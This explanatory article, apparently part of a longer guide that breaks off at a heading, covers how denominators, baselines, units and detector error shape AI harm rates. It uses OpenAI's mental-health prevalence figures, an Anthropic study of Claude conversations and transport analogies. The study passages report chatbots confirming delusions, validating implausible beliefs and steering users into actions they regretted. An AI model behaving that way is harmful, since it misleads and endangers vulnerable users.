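# Choosing denominators and baselines for judging AI harm rates

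## What a harm rate is made of

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of exposure in which they could have occurred. Road-safety statisticians divide deaths by miles driven, and drug-safety researchers divide side effects by patients treated. Companies, regulators and critics now use similar rates to judge chatbots, driverless cars and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). They can draw opposite conclusions from the same records if they make different choices about what to count, what to divide by and what to compare the result with.

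According to OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), around 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The corresponding shares of messages are smaller, at 0.05% and 0.01%. OpenAI described such conversations as "extremely rare".

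ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so reporters multiplied 800 million by 0.15% to get 1.2 million people. The result went into headlines such as Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* noted that the numbers may look low as percentages but are "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* did the same calculation for messages, using OpenAI's count of about 18 billion a week.

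| Sign, in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages | Messages, out of 18 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

"Extremely rare" and "more than a million" describe the same data. The first refers to a share of about one user in 667, and the second is that share multiplied by a very large user base. If ChatGPT doubled its users and the new ones resembled the old, the count would double and the share would stay the same. Neither description shows whether ChatGPT harmed anyone, because both are based on what users wrote.

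The coverage mostly left out OpenAI's caveats. OpenAI called the shares its best current estimates and warned that they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. When events are this uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the result substantially, partly because any detector raises some false alarms. Some users also belong to more than one of the three groups, but Gizmodo's total of "nearly three million people" adds the groups as if none did (1.2 + 0.56 + 1.2 = 2.96 million). OpenAI did not publish the overlap. With the greatest possible overlap, the number of distinct people would be 1.2 million (own arithmetic).

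The two suicide figures also measure different things. The user share covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message share is broader and covers explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent, so one can't be converted into the other by division. heise online's *ChatGPT* misreported the 0.15% user share as a share of weekly conversations, a figure OpenAI did not give.

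These estimates are more than a year old, and OpenAI's later posts on the subject have not replaced them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million in February but gave no new prevalence. Two OpenAI posts from May also gave no rate. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) called serious safety situations "rare", and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) called cases that need added caution "much rarer" than safe interactions. Applying the old share to the new user count would give 0.0015 × 900 million = 1.35 million people (own arithmetic), but that assumes the share held steady. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often and that its users have become more global and more diverse, and either change could raise or lower the share.

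### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from epidemiology, the study of how disease and injury are distributed in populations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerator | The count of harmful events, which depends on a definition, a severity threshold and a way of detecting them | Responses in a week that give a suicidal user instructions |
| Denominator | The amount of exposure that divides the count | All messages about suicide in that week |
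| Unit of exposure | What the denominator counts | Users per week, messages, hours, miles |
| Opportunity | An occasion on which the harm could actually have happened | A message about suicide, but not a request for a recipe |
| Incidence | New cases arising in a population over a stated period | Users who write about suicide this week for the first time |
| Prevalence | The share of a population that has a condition at a given time or during a stated period | All users who write about suicide this week, first time or not |
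| Absolute risk | The probability of the harm over a stated exposure | 23 bad responses per 100 test conversations |
| Relative risk | One absolute risk divided by another | 9 per 100 against 23 per 100, or 0.39 |
| Background rate | The rate at which an event occurs in a population regardless of the product under study | The share of young adults who think seriously of suicide in a year |
| Counterfactual baseline | The harm the same people would have suffered had the AI system not been available | Suicide attempts among ChatGPT's users in a world without it |

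OpenAI's weekly shares are prevalences, so adding them up doesn't give the number of people who wrote about suicide in a year. A person who writes about it every week is counted in all 52 weeks. If the same 1.2 million people were counted each week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If 1.2 million different people were counted each week, it would be 52 × 1.2 million = 62.4 million (own arithmetic, with both patterns invented as extremes). The real number is somewhere in between, and we can't narrow it down from the weekly share alone.

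A relative change in risk is of little use without the starting rate. In OpenAI's automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the earlier version of GPT-5 scored 77% for compliance with the company's desired behaviour, and the updated version scored 91%. Failures fell from 23 to 9 per 100, an absolute fall of 14 percentage points and a relative fall of 61% (14 ÷ 23, own arithmetic).

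For live traffic, OpenAI gave only a relative figure, an estimated 65% reduction in the rate of responses that fall short. If the model previously fell short in a hypothetical 10% of the nine million weekly messages with suicidal indicators, the update would have cut bad responses from 900,000 a week to 315,000. If it fell short in a hypothetical 0.1%, the same 65% reduction would have cut them from 9,000 to 3,150. The test scores cannot be used to work out the actual rate in live traffic, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their likelihood of going wrong and warned that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

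heise online stumbled here too. From OpenAI's overall claim of a 65 to 80% reduction it concluded that more than 20% of responses still miss the mark. What remains is 20 to 35% of the earlier failures, however many those were. OpenAI's post on context from May 2026 has the same gap: safe-response performance in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", with no score before or after. If that means a relative rise in the share of safe responses, the earlier share can have been at most two-thirds, because 1.5 × 2/3 is already 100% (own arithmetic).

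The nine million messages can also be the numerator, if we want to know how much of ChatGPT's traffic concerns suicide, or the denominator, if we want to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to someone suicidal. They are the denominator in the second case because they are the opportunities for that failure. Dividing the same number of bad responses by all 18 billion messages would make the rate 2,000 times smaller, even though the responses would be no better.

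A baseline is a rate against which an observed harm rate is compared, and the two kinds in the table serve different purposes. Platformer set OpenAI's figures beside a background rate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, which reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This figure is good evidence that suicidal thinking is common with or without chatbots. But it is a yearly rate for one age group in one country, so it would need adjusting for a fair comparison with a weekly share of users worldwide.

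Judging whether an intervention changed a rate requires a counterfactual. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenage users, with figures mainly about time and behaviour. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures work. But chats also end without reminders, and unless we know how many similar conversations stop within five minutes without one, we can't tell whether the reminders had a large effect or none.

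### One user, many classes

A rate that is correct for a population may not be the right rate for a given person. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases whose frequency one uses to judge the case at hand. The English logician John Venn discussed the problem in *The Logic of Chance* in the nineteenth century, using the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. To estimate the probability that Smith will live to sixty-one, one could use the survival rate of fifty-year-old Englishmen or that of people with consumption. The two rates differ, and Smith belongs to both groups and to many others.

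Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, named the reference class problem in the twentieth century. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps when the classes nest inside one another, but often they don't.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a standard example. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten have paid. Ten of those attending are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if one goes by the whole crowd, 10% if one goes by the Scouts and 33% if one goes by the Canadians. Neither of the smaller groups contains the other, and the group that fits Alfred exactly has one member, about whom nobody has data. (Taken literally, the totals give Alfred away: nine paying Scouts and two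 paying Canadians make eleven, one more than the ten who paid, so the person in both groups must have paid. The example works only if one ignores this.)

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that versions of the reference class problem arise both for the view that a probability is just a frequency and for rival accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

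Roth and Tolbert accept that data cannot settle the matter for Alfred, but they claim the problem gets easier when someone makes predictions about many people at once. Suppose two models of user risk fit all the available statistics equally well, yet for the same 10,000 users one predicts harm in 10% of cases and the other in 30%. (The numbers are invented.) Those users form a large reference class, so an analyst can check what happened to them. If harm occurred in 12% of cases, the second model is wrong about that group and needs correcting. Repeating this step shrinks the disagreement until the models differ substantially only about a small fraction of people.

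There is some reason to trust rates for large groups more than judgments about individuals, if someone has data on the outcomes. Outsiders mostly lack that data for ChatGPT. A seventeen-year-old with a history of depression who talks to the chatbot for hours at night could be counted among weekly users, teenagers, people with depression or heavy users, but OpenAI's October 2025 post gives a figure only for weekly users as a whole.

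### Three questions for one rate

Much of the disagreement over the ChatGPT figures comes from treating the answer to one question as the answer to another. A parent, for example, wants to know how likely their child is to be harmed. Answering that requires an absolute risk per user, over a stated period, among users similar to the child.

A health ministry is more likely to ask how much harm there is in total, which is the rate times the exposure. A chatbot with a higher rate can still have less total harm. Suppose a small, hypothetical rival to ChatGPT has one million weekly users, and 1.5% of them show suicidal intent, ten times ChatGPT's share. That is 15,000 users a week, against ChatGPT's 1.2 million. The rival's users look far worse off on average, but most of the people who may need help are on ChatGPT.

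How much of the harm the AI caused is a separate matter again, and neither the rate nor the total can settle it. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users come to harm in a year. If 950 of them would have done so without the chatbot, it caused a net 50 cases, or 5 per 100,000 users. If the number without it would have been 1,040, the chatbot prevented a net 40. In both cases the risk per user is 0.1% and the total is 1,000. Even the net figure can mislead, since 50 extra cases might mean 150 people harmed and 100 others saved. (All these inputs are invented.)

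Platformer asked how far chatbots trigger or worsen the conditions that OpenAI had counted. OpenAI rightly pointed out that emotional distress exists in every society, so a growing user base will include some people in distress. Many of the 1.2 million would probably have been suicidal anyway, but their conversations with the chatbot may still have left them worse or better off.

The choices behind a rate depend on one another, so their order matters. The event comes first, because nobody can tell which occasions were opportunities for it until someone has decided whether to count a mention of suicide, a dangerous reply or a death. The exposure comes next, followed by a baseline that uses the same event and unit. The uncertainty in both rates, from detection errors as well as chance, comes after that, because a gap smaller than the error is a poor reason to act. The response, whether a warning,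 a redesign or nothing, should come last, because an organisation that starts with the response it prefers can usually find a denominator to support it. OpenAI, for example, reports a rate of one in 667 users but one in 2,000 messages, even though the message rate covers a wider event.

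## Defining the harm and correcting for detection errors

Harm involving a chatbot usually develops in steps, and researchers can count cases at any step. Suppose a man in a manic episode tells a chatbot that he can predict the price of bitcoin from the phases of the moon. The chatbot agrees with him, he invests his savings and he loses them. This case has five steps: the user's state, a risky conversation, a bad response by the model, an act and an injury. It could have stopped before any of the last four steps. Many people in a manic episode never tell a chatbot about their plans, chatbots often respond well, and users often ignore bad advice.

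Published rates describe different steps toward harm. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 mostly describe what users wrote. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and mainly judged whether a conversation could lead the user astray. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of Danish psychiatric records for patients whom chatbots seemed to have harmed.

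| Step | In the example | A published figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's state | The man is manic | 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI |
| Risky conversation | He describes his bitcoin theory | 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent | OpenAI |
| Bad response | The chatbot agrees | In 0.076% of Claude conversations, Claude seems to have confirmed a delusion or made up information | Sharma and colleagues |
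| Act | He invests his savings | In 0.018% of Claude conversations, the user seems to have acted against their own values after Claude's advice | Sharma and colleagues |
| Injury | He loses the money | Chatbot use seems to have worsened the illness of 38 out of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | Aarhus University |

The top and bottom rows give the same rate, since 38 ÷ 54,000 is also 0.07% (own arithmetic), but OpenAI's share covers people who may be ill for any reason, while the Danish share covers people whom a chatbot may have made worse. The Danish denominator is every patient whose records the researchers screened, including any who never used a chatbot, and the numerator leaves out everyone whose chatbot use staff did not record. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, said the cases were only "the tip of the iceberg". The researchers also stressed that they had not shown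 that chatbots caused the harm.

Some evidence of harm has no denominator. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 19 chat logs from people who reported psychological harm to themselves or a relative. Like voluntary incident reports, these logs can show how harm happens but not how often.

A company can observe the early steps most easily because it has the chat logs, but those steps are the furthest from harm. Injuries matter most, but they mostly happen where the company can't see them. The middle step is hard to measure because experts disagree about what counts as a bad response. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, they agreed only 71–77% of the time. Anyone publishing a rate still has to choose a step and a severity threshold, just as road-safety regulators must decide how serious a crash has to be before a company reports it.

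### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment, which means that a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own or acts against their own values. Chat logs rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, of three kinds:

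- Reality distortion potential: Claude could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming an imaginary plot against them.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgments to Claude, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential: the user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude, such as what to write to that partner.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233, or 7.35% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. For reality distortion potential, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be mild, validating a questionable belief moderate, and confirming a delusion severe. For the other two kinds, the rating depends largely on how much the user delegates to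 Claude. Someone who tells Claude "I only trust your ethical guidance" would be at the severe end.

Anthropic, in its own summary of the study, gives these approximate rates:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe conversations in the sample (own arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1,140 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
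| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

The results depend heavily on the threshold. Counting every conversation rated mild or worse would raise the rate for reality distortion from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 46 (own arithmetic). The ranking would also change, because action distortion is the most common kind at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level.

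Anthropic's summary defines severe disempowerment as a state in which the user's autonomous judgment is "fundamentally compromised", but the classifier's instructions set a lower threshold. A single response can count as severe reality distortion potential if Claude endorses something extremely implausible and the stakes are very high. A reader who knows only the summary might therefore mistake the figure of 1,140 for a count of people who had lost the ability to think for themselves.

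Rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. (The chart in Anthropic's summary puts all three rates somewhat higher.) The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. The average across all topics was between about 0.9% and 1.9%. The researchers found 7,200, 7,883 and 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential of the three kinds, which makes 28,255 conversations (1.9% of the sample) if no conversation fell into more than one group, or 13,172 (0.9%) if the groups overlapped as much as possible. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were therefore roughly four to nine times as likely as the average conversation to have such potential (own arithmetic).

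Sharma and colleagues also converted their rates into daily totals. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, and about 300,000 in which the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. They assumed the 100 million figure and call it conservative given ChatGPT's size. Their weaker assumption is that Claude's rates apply to other chatbots. They expect rates to differ substantially between companies, because the models behave differently and attract different users.

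They are just as clear that potential harm is not confirmed harm. In one of the classifier's examples of a severe case, a user believes her husband is poisoning her, and the AI calls her concerns "very serious" and encourages her to leave at once. The classifier sees only the chat, so it can't check whether he is poisoning her, and if he is, the AI may have saved her life.

To get closer to actual harm, the researchers looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief or done something they regretted. They found the first in 0.048% of conversations and the second in 0.018%, and found no distorted value judgments. These rates equal about 720 and 270 conversations, or roughly 10% and 2% of those with moderate or severe potential for the same kind of harm (own arithmetic). Some users wrote that they had sent a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers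 consider the rates a likely lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but it assumes that the classifier rarely raised false alarms, and the researchers had only a handful of real cases on which to check it.

### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

A detector can miss real cases and flag harmless ones. Epidemiologists describe its accuracy with three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are real cases.

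Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is, and people tend to underestimate how much. Suppose that 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. (Both accuracy figures are invented. OpenAI's post does not give them for its own system.) Among a million users, we would then see:

| | Signs really present | Signs absent | Total |
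| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 0.163% of users, more than twice the true share, and only 39% of its flags are correct (630 ÷ 1,629). It wrongly flags just one healthy user in a thousand, but there are more than 1,400 healthy users for every ill one. OpenAI said in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

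If we know how accurate the detector is, we can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

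In the example, the corrected rate is (0.001629 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000629 / 0.899 ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%, which matches the true rate.

Now suppose the specificity is 99.8% instead, and the flagged share is still 0.163%. The formula gives (0.001629 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.998 − 1) = −0.0004, or −0.04%. This impossible negative rate arises because a detector with that specificity would flag 0.2% of users even if none of them were ill, which is slightly more than were actually flagged. False alarms alone could explain all the flags, so the data are compatible with no true cases. The estimate reaches zero at a specificity of about 99.84%. Lowering the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point has therefore reduced the estimate from 700 ill users per million to possibly zero. Sensitivity matters far less here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, with specificity at 99.9%, the estimate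 would rise only from 0.07% to 0.079% (own arithmetic).

OpenAI does not say whether its 0.07% is the share of people its system flagged or an estimate already corrected for errors. If it is the flagged share, the same reasoning shows that the detector's specificity must have been at least about 99.93%, because a worse detector would have flagged more than 0.07% of people by mistake (own arithmetic).

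*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses an AI model to estimate the share of views that goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of all flags are wrong. The team therefore tunes the model mainly to avoid false positives, as long as it still catches enough violations, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

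A corrected rate is only as reliable as the accuracy estimates used to calculate it. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this rate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If she had tested negative, the estimated specificity would have been 100% and the corrected rate about 5.7% (own arithmetic).

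A detector that misses most cases undercounts harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI model that checks the work of other AI systems handling customer transactions. The model caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect, and on one set of conversations it flagged nothing. No correction can recover the true rate for that set, because there are no detections to scale up. If a company reports almost no flagged incidents, it may have a safe product or a poor detector, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

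### Could the severe cases all be false alarms?

False positives could account for the entire severe rate of 1 in 1,300 if Claude is no better than people at telling harmless conversations from manipulative ones. A person who read a thousand harmless conversations would probably misread at least one as deeply manipulative, especially if many of the users were asking for advice.

Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human judgment, but the check was too small to settle this. A human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales (the three kinds of potential and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI), which gave 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74.29% of them exactly and came within one level on 96.29%. That is 260 exact matches, 77 ratings off by one level and 13 off by more (own arithmetic).

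That is decent agreement on a subjective task. But the objection depends on how often the classifier calls a conversation severe when it isn't, and overall agreement doesn't measure that. The researchers deliberately included extra severe cases, which helps test whether the classifier recognises them but leaves fewer ordinary conversations on which it could raise a false alarm. Even if all 50 conversations had been harmless and the classifier had made no mistakes, that would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that its false-positive rate was below about 6% (own arithmetic, using the rule of thumb that the upper limit is three divided by the number of cases).

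The first stage of sorting helps because Haiku removed almost 93% of conversations before Opus rated any, so most harmless chats could not become false positives. For every severe reality distortion flag to be a mistake, Opus would have had to misjudge 1,140 of the remaining 110,233 conversations, or about 1% (own arithmetic). That is ten times the error rate in the objection, but the validation does not rule it out, and these conversations were also the hardest to judge.

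Most of the classifier's disagreements with the human were by a single level, so many false "severe" flags were probably moderate cases rather than harmless conversations. Suppose that all 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential were really moderate. Opus would only need to have rated 16% of them one level too high to produce all 1,140 severe flags (own arithmetic). In the validation, 22% of all ratings were off by one level in either direction. The combined rate for moderate and severe cases, about 1 in 200, is harder to attribute to classifier error, since that would take a false-positive rate of 6.5% among the conversations that Opus rated. Dobi and colleagues report that false positives at Pinterest are also rarely harmless content and are typically borderline.

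Screening also misses some cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku removed 11.7% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Correcting for this alone would raise the rates by about 13% (1 ÷ 0.883, own arithmetic), a small change compared with the possible effect of false alarms.

So the objection is good against the severe rate but weaker against the study as a whole. We should read "1 in 1,300" as the share of conversations that Claude flagged as severe, and the true share could be well below that or somewhat above it. The study explicitly does not offer "high-precision estimates". Its 95% confidence intervals may suggest otherwise, for example 0.045–0.052% for users who adopted distorted beliefs, but they are narrow because the sample is huge, and they cover only sampling error, not the classifier's mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*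 (2026) accounts for both by recalculating its corrected rate 10,000 times, each time varying the classifier's sensitivity and specificity along with the sample.

The most direct test would be to have people read a few hundred of the 1,140 flagged conversations and count the severe ones. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented that for ordinary traffic. But users who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button share the full conversation with the company, and the validation set came from those conversations. Reviewing a larger sample of flagged conversations from the same source would answer much of the objection, at least for users who give feedback.

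### Why a trend can be right when the level is wrong

A biased detector can still show whether things are getting better or worse, as long as its error rates stay the same. If the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania doubles from 0.07% to 0.14%, the share flagged by the invented detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity rises from 0.163% to 0.226%. Both flagged shares are too high, but the direction is right, and the increase of 0.063 percentage points is close to the true increase of 0.07. The relative increase is misleadingly small, at 39% instead of 100%, because false alarms make up much of the flagged share and barely changed.

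A change in the detector can create a trend where none exists. Suppose the true share stays at 0.07% and an update lowers the specificity from 99.9% to 99.8%. The flagged share rises by 61%, from 0.163% to 0.263%, although no more users are ill (own arithmetic). This is why OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. A published share of 0.10% next year could reflect more people in distress, a broader definition of distress or a detector that catches more of it. Similarly, the number of entries about harmful chatbot use in the Danish records rose over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff who had become more aware of chatbots.

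To measure trends, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. This avoided the most obvious source of error, a change in classifiers during the period. Moderate and severe potential for harm became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within those topics.

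But using the same classifier does not guarantee the same error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that an AI judge's error rates can be reused for different models only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Anthropic released new Claude models during the year, and the classifier may have misjudged their style more or less often. The people in the sample may have changed too. As models improved, fewer users may have pressed the button to complain about simple mistakes, which would leave a larger share of emotional conversations. The study that reported the increase mentions this possibility and says that the cause can't be identified.

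Companies can at least avoid mistaking changes in the detector for changes in the actual rate of harm. When they introduce a new detector, they can run it and the old one on the same conversations and publish both rates. If they still have the older data, they can also apply the new detector to it, as Sharma and colleagues did. When Pinterest sees a sudden increase, according to Dobi and colleagues, its team relabels the same sample and has experts check the items that most influenced the result before accepting that the increase is real. If the AI model caused the error, the team corrects the figures for the affected days.

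## Choosing the unit of exposure: users, conversations, messages or hours

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for a week. Each person has ten conversations, which take two hours in total, and gets five replies in each conversation. One person gets four dangerous replies, all in the same conversation. Dangerous replies have then reached one user in 1,000 and appeared in one conversation in 10,000. They make up one reply in 12,500, and there is one for every 500 hours of use. All four rates are correct, but a company that wanted to look safe would probably quote the rate per reply because it is the smallest number.

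| Unit | Useful for finding out | What it leaves out | Who tends to prefer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User-week | How many people have a problem at the moment | Whether they are the same people as last week | Journalists, and companies that count their audience by the week |
| User-year | How likely a person is to have the problem within a year | How much each person used the product | Parents and health ministries, who are used to yearly statistics |
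| Conversation | How often a chat goes wrong at some point | How long the chat was | Researchers who work with chat logs |
| Message | How often the model makes a given mistake | How many people the mistakes affected | Engineers who compare two versions of a model |
| Hour of use | How much harm goes with a given amount of time | What people did in that time, and whether the tenth hour is worse than the first | People who study or regulate screen time |

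The last column is a rough generalisation. The conversation is probably the least stable of the five units, because its length depends on users' habits and the product's design. If someone gets 100 replies in a week and one is bad, the rate is 5% of conversations if they open 20 chats and 100% if they keep everything in one. So the rate Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, 1 in 1,300 conversations, can't be compared directly with a rate for a companion app whose users continue the same chat for months.

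### When the ranking depends on the unit

Changing the unit can also change which of two products looks safer. Transport is the standard example. Elliott (2009), in *Transport safety*, gives death rates for travellers in Britain in three units:

| Mode | Deaths per billion km | Deaths per billion hours | Deaths per billion trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air | 0.1 | 76 | 290 |
| Rail | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
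| Bus or coach | 0.3 | 6 | 3 |
| Car | 2.6 | 100 | 36 |
| Walking | 36 | 150 | 40 |
| Cycling | 32 | 380 | 120 |
| Motorcycle | 110 | 4,300 | 1,900 |

Flying is about 26 times safer than driving per kilometre and slightly safer per hour, but eight times as dangerous per trip. Walking is a little more dangerous than cycling per kilometre but much safer per hour. Most of this variation comes from how people use each mode. Dividing the rate per trip by the rate per kilometre gives an average flight of roughly 2,900 km and an average car trip of 14 km (own arithmetic), so the per-trip rates in the last column compare long flights with short drives.

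The right unit is whatever stays the same across the options. *Safe as houses*, an article in the British mathematics magazine *Plus*, gives the example of a traveller going from London to Edinburgh, who should compare deaths per kilometre because the distance is about the same by any route. Someone who wants to travel for three hours, no matter how far, should compare deaths per hour. Deaths per trip is more useful when the destination depends on the mode of travel, as when a family will either drive to a nearby beach or fly to Spain.

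Even with the right unit, an average rate can mislead if the risk isn't spread evenly over that unit. Plus points out that the most dangerous parts of a flight are take-off and landing, which happen once per flight however far the plane goes. An average rate per kilometre is therefore too low for short flights and too high for long ones.

The reversal between flying and driving is also less certain than the table suggests. Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament, gives 0, 6 and 4 deaths per 100 million passenger journeys on UK airlines in 1998, 1999 and 2000, against 4 in cars each year. The simple average for air is 3.3, which makes flying slightly safer per trip. Elliott's figure for flying is equivalent to 29, almost nine times as high (own arithmetic), partly because it reflects the safety of airlines worldwide. Flying has a much clearer advantage in serious injuries, with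 1 to 6 per 100 million journeys against 41 to 45 for cars.

People with a stake in the result can choose the unit that favours them. Railfuture, a British group that campaigns for rail, wrote that "in terms of time spent on the journey" trains are even safer than planes. Elliott's figures support this, with 5 deaths per billion hours by train and 76 by plane. But the same table shows equal death rates per kilometre. In the 1999 figures that Plus used, flying was 45 times safer per kilometre, with 0.02 deaths per billion kilometres against 0.9 for rail, though that year included a major rail crash.

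Often, though, people use a unit because nobody has published rates in any other. When a member of parliament asked for death rates by distance and by time spent travelling, the minister replied that the information was not readily available in that form and that only some rates per kilometre existed (Hansard, 2002). Outsiders who want to judge a chatbot likewise mostly have to use whatever unit the company reports.

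Two rates may also appear to share a unit when they don't. In *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, Evans, Frick and Schwing criticised a popular comparison of 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air with 24 by road. The air figure is passenger deaths per passenger mile, while the road figure is all deaths, including those of pedestrians, per vehicle mile. If the average car carried 1.5 people (an invented number), just switching to passenger miles would cut the road rate from 24 to 16.

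### Safer coal and more dangerous mines

In transport, the unit changes a comparison between two things at the same time. It can also change the direction of a trend, as Crouch and Wilson showed in a 1982 book with the example of American coal mining. Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, retells it with these figures:

| | 1950 | 1970 | Change (own arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
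| Coal produced, million tons | 516 | 603 | +17% |
| People working daily | 483,000 | 144,000 | −70% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.81 | +36% |

New machines let each miner produce almost four times as much coal, about 4,190 tons a year instead of 1,070. The death rate per ton is the death rate per miner divided by the tons each miner produces, so it fell even though a miner's chance of dying rose by a third. Total deaths more than halved, from around 600 a year to around 250 (own arithmetic), mainly because many miners had lost their jobs.

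Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton of coal was the more appropriate measure from a national point of view, because the country needs a certain amount of coal. They thought deaths per worker was more relevant for a labour leader, and recommended showing decision-makers both measures. Laird objects that this makes the aggregate figure look like the public interest and the workers' risk look like the complaint of a special interest. He also doubts that analysts will think of every relevant way to present the data.

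Laird is right that choosing a unit is partly a moral choice, but he goes too far when he says that mining "was not getting safer". Deaths fell while coal output rose, though the miners who remained faced a higher risk. Longer hours might explain the rise per miner, because a miner who works more hours in a year has more time to have an accident. Only a rate per hour worked could show whether the work itself had become more dangerous.

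A chatbot's messages can play the part of the coal. Suppose a company redesigns its product so that the typical user gets 80 replies a week instead of 20, and the share of bad replies falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The company can truthfully announce that it has halved its error rate. But the average user now gets 0.04 bad replies a week instead of 0.02, which is twice as many. (The numbers are invented.)

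### From messages to people

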